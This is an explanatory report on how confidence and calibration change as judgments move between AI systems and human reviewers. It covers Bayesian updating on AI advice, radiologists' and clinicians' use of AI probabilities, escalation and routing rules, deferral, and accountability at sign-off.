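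Someone who counts the agents as independent can still read too much into their agreement. Lin and colleagues describe a test by Huang and co-authors that removes other agents' messages from an agent's input and checks whether that agent's vote changes. The test gives less weight to votes that change, which yields an estimate of how many independent opinions the group holds.

The baseline pipelines in the MASCAL experiments show more directly how handovers affect confidence. Accuracy fell from 47% with one handover to 32% with two and 17% with three, partly because the longer chains dealt with harder questions. Brier scores worsened from 0.450 to 0.521 and 0.674. Stating roughly 90% confidence in every answer would give about the same scores at every chain length, and also for the single agent with no handover. Confidence in these pipelines therefore seems to have started too high and stayed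 there as accuracy fell, rather than rising with each handover.

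## What does a human reviewer do with an AI's confidence?

A person eventually reads what the models produce. In the supplier example, the analyst sees an AI's answer and its confidence, and must then state a probability. Researchers have studied this step more directly than most others in the chain. In two of the main experiments, people stated probabilities, which the researchers compared with correct answers or with an expert panel's diagnoses. The others mainly scored the answers people chose, so they measured accuracy rather than calibration.

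### How far the reviewer should move

Suppose that similar suppliers miss 20% of their deadlines. The analyst has talked to this one and puts the chance at 40%. A calibrated AI system then gives 70%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the analyst's best answer:

final odds = own odds × *r*

Here *r* is how many times as likely the AI is to give 70% when a deadline will be missed as when it will be met, among cases that look the same to the analyst. The value of *r* depends on what the AI has seen. A probability of 40% is odds of 0.67.

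| What the AI's 70% draws on | *r* | Right final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only evidence the analyst already has | 1 | 40% |
| All the analyst's evidence and more | 3.5 | 70% |
| Entirely separate evidence | 9.3 | 86% |

With separate evidence, the answer is higher than either starting number, because both are above the base rate of 20%.

Agreement between a human and an AI matters most when the event is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. Two flags raise it to 83.1% if the errors are independent, but leave it at 6.5% if the doctor and the AI always flag the same people.

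Amin and colleagues also model partial overlap in evidence when a reviewer estimates a quantity, such as the length of a delay. Each party's opinion is an average of equally informative pieces of evidence, and the overlap *λ* is the share of the AI's pieces that the reviewer already has. Suppose the reviewer has nine pieces, plus background knowledge worth one more. The AI has four, and the reviewer already has three of them, so *λ* is 0.75. The reviewer's expected squared error, in the model's units, is 0.100 when working alone and 0.097 if they combine the two opinions correctly. If they treat the AI's opinion as independent, the error rises to 0.102 but they believe it has fallen to 0.071, so they become much more confident in a slightly worse estimate.

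In this model, advice harms a reviewer who ignores the overlap whenever

AI's pieces < (2*λ* − 1) × reviewer's pieces, including background knowledge

In the example, 4 is less than 0.5 × 10. If the overlap is half or less, the advice always helps. A more capable AI can help even a reviewer who double-counts, but if the AI keeps improving, it eventually does better alone than with that reviewer.

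### What readers infer from an answer's wording

Many reviewers see only the AI's text, with no confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence, calculated from word probabilities, with readers' confidence in the models' answers. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

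When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their probabilities were much worse calibrated than the models' internal ones. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were mostly overconfident. Their probabilities were also much worse than the models' internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, but readers rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

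Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread their sample across the models' confidence levels, and in that sample GPT-3.5 answered 55% of questions correctly and PaLM 2 answered 50%. Readers may reasonably have expected the models to do better. The choice of questions doesn't explain the lost discrimination, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

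In a second experiment, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence followed the wording, as it should. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none). An editor who adds supporting reasons to a claim may therefore make the next reader more confident without helping them judge whether it is right.

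Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two already agreed. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, but the answers they chose were no more accurate, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Better calibration and discrimination would still be useful in a review chain, since a reviewer who can't fix a doubtful answer can at least flag it for the next reviewer.

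### Learning to correct a biased score

A reviewer who works with the same AI for months might learn that when it reports 90% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can make this correction in their heads. They told 200 people that an AI was judging which colour was most common among moving dots, and showed them the AI's answer and its confidence. In each of 50 trials, people said whether they thought the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The AI was right in half of the trials. The dot counts were equal, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence meant.

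| AI's confidence | Typical value when right | Typical value when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. Li and Steyvers fitted a model of each person's beliefs and estimated that people first treated a stated 50% as about 65%. By the end, those with the overconfident AI treated it as about 13%, and those with the underconfident AI as about 92%.

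People found the reversed score much harder to use. In that group, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Reversed scores do occur in practice, though few organisations would knowingly use one. For example, Llama's forecasts on the household tasks described earlier tended to be higher for the runs that failed.

These results probably overstate how well people learn. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so an ideal observer could have been 97% accurate. GPT-3.5's confidence was far less informative, and people learn less from each outcome when the score is noisier. Participants also got feedback within seconds, whereas an analyst who reviews delivery forecasts may wait months for each outcome and would need years to see 50. Finally, participants answered only yes or no,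 so the experiment shows only that they moved their cut-off to the right place, which is easier than stating a calibrated probability.

### What radiologists did with an AI's probabilities

Unlike the dots experiment, which removed the reviewer's own knowledge, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied reviewers who had plenty of it. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to state the probability that patients had particular chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. In some cases they also saw the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from an AI system trained on about 224,000 X-rays, or both. Some radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI, so the researchers could compare each person's two answers.

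Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the judgments of five experienced chest radiologists served as the standard of truth. The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the participating radiologists. A formula that combined its probabilities with theirs was more accurate still, so collaboration could improve on the AI alone.

With the AI's help, the radiologists' probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they were no closer to the panel's diagnoses. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The AI's benefits and harms nearly cancelled out. It helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that a condition was absent.

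The main measure of error was the average gap between the stated probability and the panel's yes or no. This doesn't measure calibration, and it rewards overconfidence, since someone who believes the probability is 30% can shrink the expected gap by stating 0%. The measure doesn't explain the pattern, though, because the radiologists' treatment decisions also got worse when the AI was uncertain, and the results held up after the researchers recalibrated each radiologist's probabilities.

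To find the cause, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with the Bayesian benchmark:

final log-odds = *d* × own log-odds + *b* × log of *r*

A perfect reviewer has *b* and *d* equal to 1 and uses the *r* that applies given their own evidence. The best-fitting model had a *d* of 0.88 and a *b* of 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent of theirs. They also used the wrong *r*, because they behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent even though both had looked at the same X-ray.

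The wrong *r* does more damage than the low weight. Giving the AI too little weight still improves the reviewer's estimate, though not by enough, whereas ignoring the overlap can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist who has studied the X-ray estimates 10%, and the AI estimates 35%. Since 35% is well above the base rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their estimate, to about 16% with the average weights. But the radiologist has already seen the shadow that raised the AI's estimate. For X-rays with such a shadow, 35% may be a low score, so the radiologist may need to lower their estimate instead.

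The data fit this account. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than they did without it, while a Bayesian with the same information would have given lower ones. In cases where ignoring the overlap should lead people the wrong way, the AI increased the average error by 0.042, whereas correct use of its probabilities would have reduced it by 0.085.

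About 60% of these radiologists had worked with AI tools before, and all of them studied 50 example cases with the AI's output before they began. Their results varied considerably, and 48% did better with the AI than without it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

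### Why a calibrated score can still mislead

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a sensible reviewer may not make the best possible decisions with a perfectly calibrated AI. The paper assumes that a sensible reviewer who would act on one claim would also act on any other claim for which their own confidence and the AI's are both at least as high. In some cases, everyone who follows this rule makes worse decisions than they could, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the reviewer's confidence ranks claims in the right order.

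Here is an example with 600 claims. The cells show how many are true.

| | AI gives 0.4 | AI gives 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst gives 0.45 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Analyst gives 0.6 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The AI and the analyst are each perfectly calibrated. For instance, of the 300 claims the AI rates at 0.6, 180 are true. But when both are most confident, only 40% of the claims are true. This could happen if both become confident after reading the same misleading announcement from the supplier.

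If acting on a true claim gains 1 and acting on a false one loses 1, the best policy is to act only when the analyst and the AI disagree, which gains 140. A sensible analyst who acts on those claims will also act when both are confident, and will gain only 120. To do better, the analyst would have to trust a claim less because both confidence levels were higher, and nobody is likely to discover that rule without detailed records.

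Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's scores human-aligned if a claim is never less likely to be true when one party's confidence is higher and the other's is no lower. When scores are aligned, some sensible rule is the best possible rule. One way to align scores is to calibrate them separately at each level of the reviewer's confidence, which is close to what Nalisnick and colleagues suggest for combining a model with a human's answer. In the example, an analyst who had said 0.45 would see 0.2 or 0.7 from the AI, and one who had said 0.6 would see 0.8 or 0.4. The analysts could then act on any claim the AI scored above 0.5 and gain the full 140.

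The analyst would have to record an estimate before seeing the AI's, and the organisation would need enough past outcomes at every level of confidence. The theorem also shows only that harmful cases exist, not how much they matter in practice.

The 2023 paper looked for them in existing data on about 15,000 predictions by 471 people across four tasks. People raised their confidence more when the AI's was higher, whatever they had thought at first, so they did seem to follow the sensible rule. People with AI advice discriminated better than the AI alone in only one task, recognising cities from photographs, which was also the task with the best-aligned scores. But the margin was tiny (84.7% against 84.4%), and the tasks differed in many other ways.

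*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design, and the researchers varied its alignment with the players by biasing which cards the players saw.

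Players whose first guess was not the pile's majority colour were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to that colour in the better-aligned groups. However, the biased cards changed the players' own evidence as well as the alignment, so the difference can't be attributed to alignment alone. A fairer test left the cards as they were in the worst-aligned group and recalibrated the AI's scores at each level of player confidence. As expected, this raised the share of best guesses, but only by about two percentage points, and the evidence of any gain was weak for players whose first guess was wrong.

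### When a less accurate AI helps more

A reviewer who knows something about the subject benefits most from an AI that shows which of its answers to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) calls this property metacognitive sensitivity, which is discrimination applied to the AI's own answers.

Suppose an analyst is right 55% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. One AI is right 66% of the time but always reports the same confidence. The analyst does best by always following it, which makes them right 66% of the time. Another AI is right only 55% of the time, but its confidence is high exactly when it is right. The analyst follows it in those cases and uses their own judgment in the other 45%, where they are right 55% of the time. Together they are right about 80% of the time (55% + 25%).

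In an experiment with 110 people, the less accurate AI won. Participants watched moving dots in four colours, guessed the most common colour, and then saw an AI's answer and confidence. On their own, they were right about 55% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | People's accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% (chance) | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 78% |
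| 55% | 99% | 78% |

The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had discrimination of 75% to 78%. At that level the gain over a constant score was only two points, so much of the benefit depends on better discrimination than those models had. People also fell short of the roughly 84% they could have reached with an AI that was 66% accurate and nearly perfect at flagging its errors.

The advantage disappears for a reviewer who knows nothing about the subject. That person should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters. This fits the earlier finding that wording that better matched the AI's confidence improved readers' confidence judgments but not their answers.

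An organisation choosing a model has more reason to look for good discrimination than good calibration, because recalibration can't add discrimination later. The dots experiment suggests that people with quick feedback can learn to correct confidence scores that are merely too high or too low.

### Over-reliance and under-use

Reviewers can err by accepting bad advice, which researchers often call automation bias, or by rejecting good advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues produced both mistakes in the same people. They had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles, then showed them advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The advice was correct for half the puzzles. In eight puzzles, correct advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice was labelled low confidence. Seven puzzles had the reverse, and five had medium-confidence labels.

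Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence labels matched whether it was correct, and by two points when they didn't. People who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it for wrong advice when that advice was labeled high-confidence. Most people who started with a wrong answer corrected it when the correct advice was labeled high-confidence, but most still ended with a wrong answer when it was labeled low-confidence.

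People under-used the AI's advice more often than they over-used it. Even when the AI was confidently wrong, people who had solved the puzzle kept their answer more often than they abandoned it. Someone who has solved a hard logic puzzle can usually see that the solution works, so they have good reason to resist, but forecasters rarely have such a check. People also followed the AI's confidence labels, although they would have lost little by ignoring them. The labels were a good guide on only eight of the 15 puzzles labeled high or low.

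People who know little about a subject tend to rely too much on an AI's judgment. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where most participants had no expertise in the subjects, 82% of their answers agreed with the model's. Long explanations and firm wording also encourage over-reliance. Experts tend to rely on the AI too little, as the low weight that radiologists gave it suggests. But an expert who draws on some of the same evidence as the AI can also rely on it too much.

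The supplier example shows how ignoring overlap can produce both errors. The analyst starts at 40%, and the AI gives 70%. With the radiologists' average weights, the analyst would move to about 56% whether or not the evidence overlapped. That relies on the AI far too little if it had separate evidence, because the right answer would be 86%, and too much if it had read only what the analyst had already read, because the right answer would still be 40%. Training analysts to trust the AI more would reduce the first error and increase the second. To avoid both, the analyst would have to know which documents the AI had read.

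## What changes when only some cases are escalated?

Most organisations can't review every case at every level, so they escalate some and let the rest through. In the supplier example, the analyst might escalate only the claims that look serious, or only those the AI was unsure about. The stated probabilities don't change, but they may no longer be calibrated for the claims that the next reviewer sees.

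Most experiments on escalation measure only accuracy. Researchers know about calibration after escalation mainly from mathematics and from a large fact-checking experiment that recorded people's probabilities as well as their answers.

### How selection can spoil a calibrated number

Suppose the AI's probabilities are calibrated and the analyst forwards every claim rated 0.6 or higher. Every claim rated 0.8 then reaches the supervisor, so 80% of those claims are still true. Any rule based only on the score preserves calibration in this way, because it treats claims with the same score alike. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) calls this property selective calibration, meaning that of the selected claims with a stated probability of *p*, a fraction *p* are true.

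An escalation rule that also depends on a second opinion can break selective calibration. Suppose the two reviewers from the earlier example, who have independent signals that are each right 80% of the time, judge a set of claims, half of which are true. A reviewer raises an alarm by rating a claim at 0.8, and the escalated report includes that rating.

| Claims that go up | Share of all claims | Figure in the report | Share that prove true |
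|---|---|---|---|
| The first reviewer raises an alarm | 50% | 0.8 | 80% |
| Either reviewer raises an alarm | 66% | 0.8 | 73% |
| Both reviewers raise an alarm | 34% | 0.8 | 94% |
| Only one of the two raises an alarm | 32% | 0.8 | 50% |

Both reviewers miss the same true claim 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so at least one raises an alarm for 96% of true claims, compared with 36% of false ones. If either alarm is enough to escalate a claim, the share of true claims among those escalated is 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.36), or 0.73. If both reviewers must raise an alarm, the share is 0.94, as calculated earlier. A confidence of 0.8 is therefore too high under the first rule and too low under the second, even though the reviewers work the same way under both.

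Breast screening programmes often escalate a case when either of two readers flags it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 15,356 women in Germany in which two radiologists read each mammogram separately and either could send it to a consensus meeting. An AI system acted as a third reader with the same power. Of the cases that an average single radiologist flagged, 9.9% turned out to be cancer. The share fell to 7.5% for cases flagged by at least one of the two radiologists, and to 5.1% when the AI's flags were included. The AI was still useful because it found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed. But it also sent the meeting 851 other cases that neither radiologist had flagged, so only about 1.2% of the cases flagged by the AI alone were cancer.

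An organisation that records why each case was escalated can recalibrate separately for each route, relabelling 0.8 as 0.73 for one route and 0.94 for another. The guarantees of conformal prediction need a similar correction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a guarantee that holds on average may fail for cases selected for follow-up. Restoring it requires comparing a selected case only with past cases that remain comparable to it after selection. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops guarantees of this kind for a range of selection rules.

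### The reviewer who sees only escalated cases

When either alarm is enough to escalate a claim, 73% of the claims that a senior reviewer sees are true, compared with 50% of all claims. Suppose this reviewer ignores the figure in the report and relies on their own signal, which is independent of the others and also right 80% of the time. The correct probability for an escalated claim is then 0.91 if the signal supports it and 0.40 if the signal contradicts it. A reviewer who assumes that only half of escalated claims are true will give 0.8 and 0.2 instead. After months of reading only escalated claims, the same reviewer might make the opposite mistake and treat 73% as the normal rate. They would then give 0.91 to an ordinary claim that their signal supports, when the correct probability is 0.8.

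Radiologists' recall decisions seem to depend on the mix of cases they see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compares two sets of readings of 758 mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In routine screening, where cancer is rare, the hospital's radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. Three study radiologists, who didn't know the proportion of cancers, recalled 81% and 33%.

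Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and subconsciously lowered their threshold. The radiologists also had no earlier images or patient histories, and their decisions didn't affect any patient, which may also have contributed. A lower threshold is sensible when half the women on the list have cancer. But it does harm if the reviewer misjudges the new base rate or keeps the lower threshold when returning to ordinary cases.

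A panel may also judge a case by who escalated it. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial of 54,991 women, the panel recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by a single radiologist but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Yet the recalls that began with the AI had an 85% higher rate of cancer, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. Together, these figures imply that AI flags led to recalls about a third as often as radiologists' flags, but to cancer diagnoses about 60% as often. The panel was probably right to treat AI flags as weaker, but it may have discounted them too much. The averages don't show whether it did, because the flags it dismissed could have been much weaker than the ones it acted on.

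### Sending each case to whoever is better

An organisation can hand over the whole decision instead of asking for another opinion. A routing rule, or router, assigns each case to either the AI or a person, and only that party answers. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that each party therefore remains as well calibrated as before.

That is true across all the cases each party could receive, but not necessarily across the cases it does receive. In the earlier batch of claims that a model rated at 0.7, half should have been rated 0.9 and half 0.5. If a router can tell the two halves apart and sends the weaker half to an analyst, the model still rates the remaining claims at 0.7, although 90% of them are true.

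The main difficulty is deciding which cases go to a person and which to the model. A router makes the fewest errors if it sends a case to the person whenever their chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence in its preferred answer. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, a router with calibrated estimates of the person's accuracy achieves the lowest possible error rate if and only if its groupings of cases separate those where the person is better from those where the model is better.

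Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on every kind of case and reports 70% confidence. An analyst is right on 95% of cases about domestic suppliers and 55% of cases about foreign ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A router that uses only the analyst's average accuracy, 75%, will send everything to the analyst. Its estimate of the analyst's accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but only 75% of the answers are right. If it could distinguish the two kinds, it would send only the domestic cases to the analyst and leave the foreign ones to the model, and 82.5% of the answers would be right.

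Now suppose the analyst's accuracy depends instead on whether they have recently spoken to the supplier, which is information the router doesn't have. The router can only use the average, so accuracy stays at 75%. Hidden information causes a loss if it ever changes which party is more accurate. This is awkward because organisations often keep human reviewers precisely for the information the system lacks.

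Expertise that the router can observe creates a different problem. To use a very discerning analyst well, the router has to learn much of what the analyst knows, and it might then not need the analyst. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining opinions is the more natural choice when the person has a lot of separate information. Their theorem concerns right and wrong answers, and they didn't test it on human decision-makers.

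### Automating the confident cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) estimated a routing policy from data on people's decisions and then tested it. The task was to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers recalibrated these estimates using about 42,000 labelled statements. In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each saw the AI's probability for 30 statements. They could search the web before entering their own, and they earned more for accurate answers.

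People classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%). They did better than the AI when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, where the AI was guessing, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying the AI, so they gave its predictions too little weight. They were also overconfident: 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false.

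Agarwal and colleagues attribute the weak response mainly to people's overconfidence in their own evidence. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the X-ray study had roughly the reverse problem. This may be because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

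People also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 0.5, although this seems to have made their own evidence only slightly worse.

These results led to a policy in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about, and people decide the rest while seeing the AI's probability estimate. The second stage tested this policy and four alternatives with 2,000 new participants.

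| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No individual predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | No individual predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |

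The first policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, and beat people who decided everything with its help by 2.6. Nearly all of the gain came from choosing who decides each case. On the uncertain cases, showing people the AI's probability added just 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The effect was small because a probability near 0.5 gives people little information.

Under the second policy, the researchers told participants that 57% of the statements they would judge were true, instead of the 65% in the whole database. This corrected for the changed base rate. An organisation that routes cases without telling its reviewers the base rate for the cases they receive might therefore get worse results.

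A better model leaves fewer cases for people to decide. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would reach 86.7% accuracy. If people decided every case with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The calculation assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Label quality also matters at this level of accuracy. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

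### What a deferral tells the reviewer

Researchers who simulate escalation often assume that when an AI abstains and passes a case to a person, that person will decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) by asking 259 clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure described in written cases. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient may have more than one cause at the same time.

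Some clinicians saw the AI's prediction for every cause. For others, the researchers hid the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". On the causes whose predictions were hidden from the second group, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the predictions and 55% when they saw the message instead.

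Deferral therefore recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. They withheld a needed treatment 42% of the time when the AI deferred, compared with 31% without AI, while the rate of unnecessary treatment was about 40% in both cases. They may have taken the deferral as a sign that the cause was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that deferral didn't mean this. The causes still on the screen may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

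*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an earlier study using a conservation task, also found that people's accuracy depended on whether they knew the AI had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. A supervisor who receives a claim marked "AI unsure" might likewise treat the mark as evidence against the claim.

### Confident errors that nobody checks

Under the fact-checking policy, the AI decided any statement it rated above 0.69 or below 0.33. The reported accuracies imply that roughly 15% of these automatic decisions were wrong, and no person reviewed them. When the AI's probabilities are calibrated, an organisation at least knows how many such errors to expect. Agarwal and colleagues could ensure calibration because they had 42,000 labelled statements, far more than most organisations will have.

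Recalibrating an AI judge on a small sample can worsen its probabilities. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that keeps its verdict when its confidence is high and escalates the case when its confidence is low. A recalibration rule fitted to 32 or 64 past judgments per task improved the judge's probabilities on one task and worsened them on two.

*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) set a confidence threshold in advance to keep errors among accepted decisions to 10%. On 200 new cases with five decisions each, escalating the least confident decisions worked better than escalating the same number at random, but more than 10% of the accepted decisions were wrong. A stricter rule accepted a case only if the system was confident in all five decisions. Only 11 cases met this rule, and 14.5% of the decisions in them were wrong.

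A poorly calibrated confidence score can still help a supervisor choose which cases to escalate. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a model's confidence often differed visibly from its accuracy, yet withholding its least confident predictions often improved results on the rest. A supervisor can use such a score to decide which cases to read first, but not to work out how many errors remain among the others.

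Fisch and colleagues propose withholding a prediction when its confidence score is unreliable, even if the score is high. They trained a second model to identify these predictions. This reduced calibration error among the accepted predictions by 18% to 25% compared with selecting by confidence alone. The system can also keep mid-range probabilities that are reliable. For example, if a patient has a 30% risk of lung cancer, a prediction of "no cancer" will probably be right, but the doctor needs to know that the risk is 30%.

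If an AI is very accurate on its confident cases, reviewing them may turn up few errors. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that an AI in a German screening programme tagged 262,055 examinations as normal. Radiologists still read them and found 45 cancers, about one in 5,800 examinations. Among the women whose radiologists used the AI, radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations the AI had tagged as normal, while the AI's alerts about examinations that a radiologist had first judged unsuspicious led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

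The few remaining errors can still be serious. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the AI gave a risk score of 2 out of 10 to a mammogram of an aggressive cancer, which one of the two radiologists spotted. If people stop reading low-scoring mammograms, a cancer like that may go unrecorded until the patient has symptoms, and until then the AI's scores will look more reliable than they are.

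## Does sign-off make judgments too bold or too cautious?

The executive in the supplier example approves the final judgment and then answers for it. Approval usually turns a probability into a yes or no. It also means the executive faces personal consequences for mistakes, which may be worse for one kind of mistake than for the other. Everyone earlier in the chain knows this, so fear of blame can affect the probability before it reaches the executive.

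Researchers have measured calibration directly in intelligence forecasts that managers had reviewed and in surveys of officials who answered alone. Neither kind of study compares the probability given for a judgment before and after approval.

### Probabilities and approval thresholds

Suppose the AI system and the analyst agree on a 30% chance that a delivery will be late. The executive can order a backup part for $20,000, and a late delivery without the backup would cost $100,000. Going without it therefore costs $30,000 on average, so the executive should place the order. The same is true whenever the probability of delay is above 20%:

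approval threshold = cost of the backup / loss it prevents

A cheaper backup would lower the threshold for ordering one, but the probability that the supplier will be late would stay the same, because it depends on the evidence. Even after the executive approves the backup order, the supplier will probably deliver on time.

An analyst who wants the backup might write 60% instead of 30%, because 30% sounds too weak to justify the expense. The executive would have approved the order at 30%. But a sales manager who warns customers only when a delay is more likely than not will now send an unjustified warning. If the analyst raises the number because delays are expensive, and the executive sets a low threshold for the same reason, they count the cost of a delay twice.

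Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, call one version of this the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. A forecaster who has overestimated an enemy argues that underestimating it would have been much worse. That is a reason to prepare for an unlikely attack, but not to overstate its probability. They also mention US Vice President Dick Cheney's alleged view that even a 1% chance of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon was too high. Someone who holds that view can still report the probability as 1%.

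Treating approvals as forecasts causes a different error. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, with an approval threshold of 0.8, a later reader who takes every approval to mean "true" and every rejection to mean "false" mislabels 320 claims. That reader's Brier score is 0.320, worse than if they had stated the base rate for every claim, even though every review decision was correct.

The signer's own threshold may also differ from the organisation's. Suppose a wasted order earns the executive a reprimand, while a late delivery is only two-thirds as damaging to them because the supplier shares the blame. The executive will want the backup only if the chance of delay is above 60%. If the estimate is 30%, the company goes without a backup it should have bought, even though the estimate was right.

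Tetlock and Mellers point out that unless accountability improves people's information or analysis, it can only change the mix of errors they make. A forecaster who fears missing a secret nuclear programme will raise more false alarms, and one who fears false alarms will miss more programmes. If these fears affect the stated probabilities as well as the decisions, comparing those probabilities with outcomes will show a different pattern for each fear.

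| Feared mistake | Shift in the probability of a threat | Pattern in the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a threat | Up | Threats occur less often than forecast |
| Raising a false alarm | Down | Threats occur more often than forecast |
| Being confidently wrong either way | Towards 50% | High forecasts come true more often than stated, and low ones less often |

"Too cautious" can therefore describe either an exaggerated warning or a timid forecast. Only the timid forecast is underconfident.

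### Canadian forecasts that managers had reviewed

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) found the timid pattern in 1,514 forecasts made by 15 Canadian intelligence analysts between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for a government unit that advises senior officials. In one forecast, an analyst judged it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Analysts chose from nine probabilities between 0 and 1. Their managers reviewed the forecasts, and other experts and officials usually contributed during drafting. Two experts from outside the unit later judged what had happened.

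The forecasts were very accurate. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for stating the base rate every time, and 94% were on the correct side of 0.5. The calibration error was 0.016, equivalent to a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Most of this error was underconfidence. On average, the analysts' confidence in the outcome they favoured was 7.6 percentage points too low.

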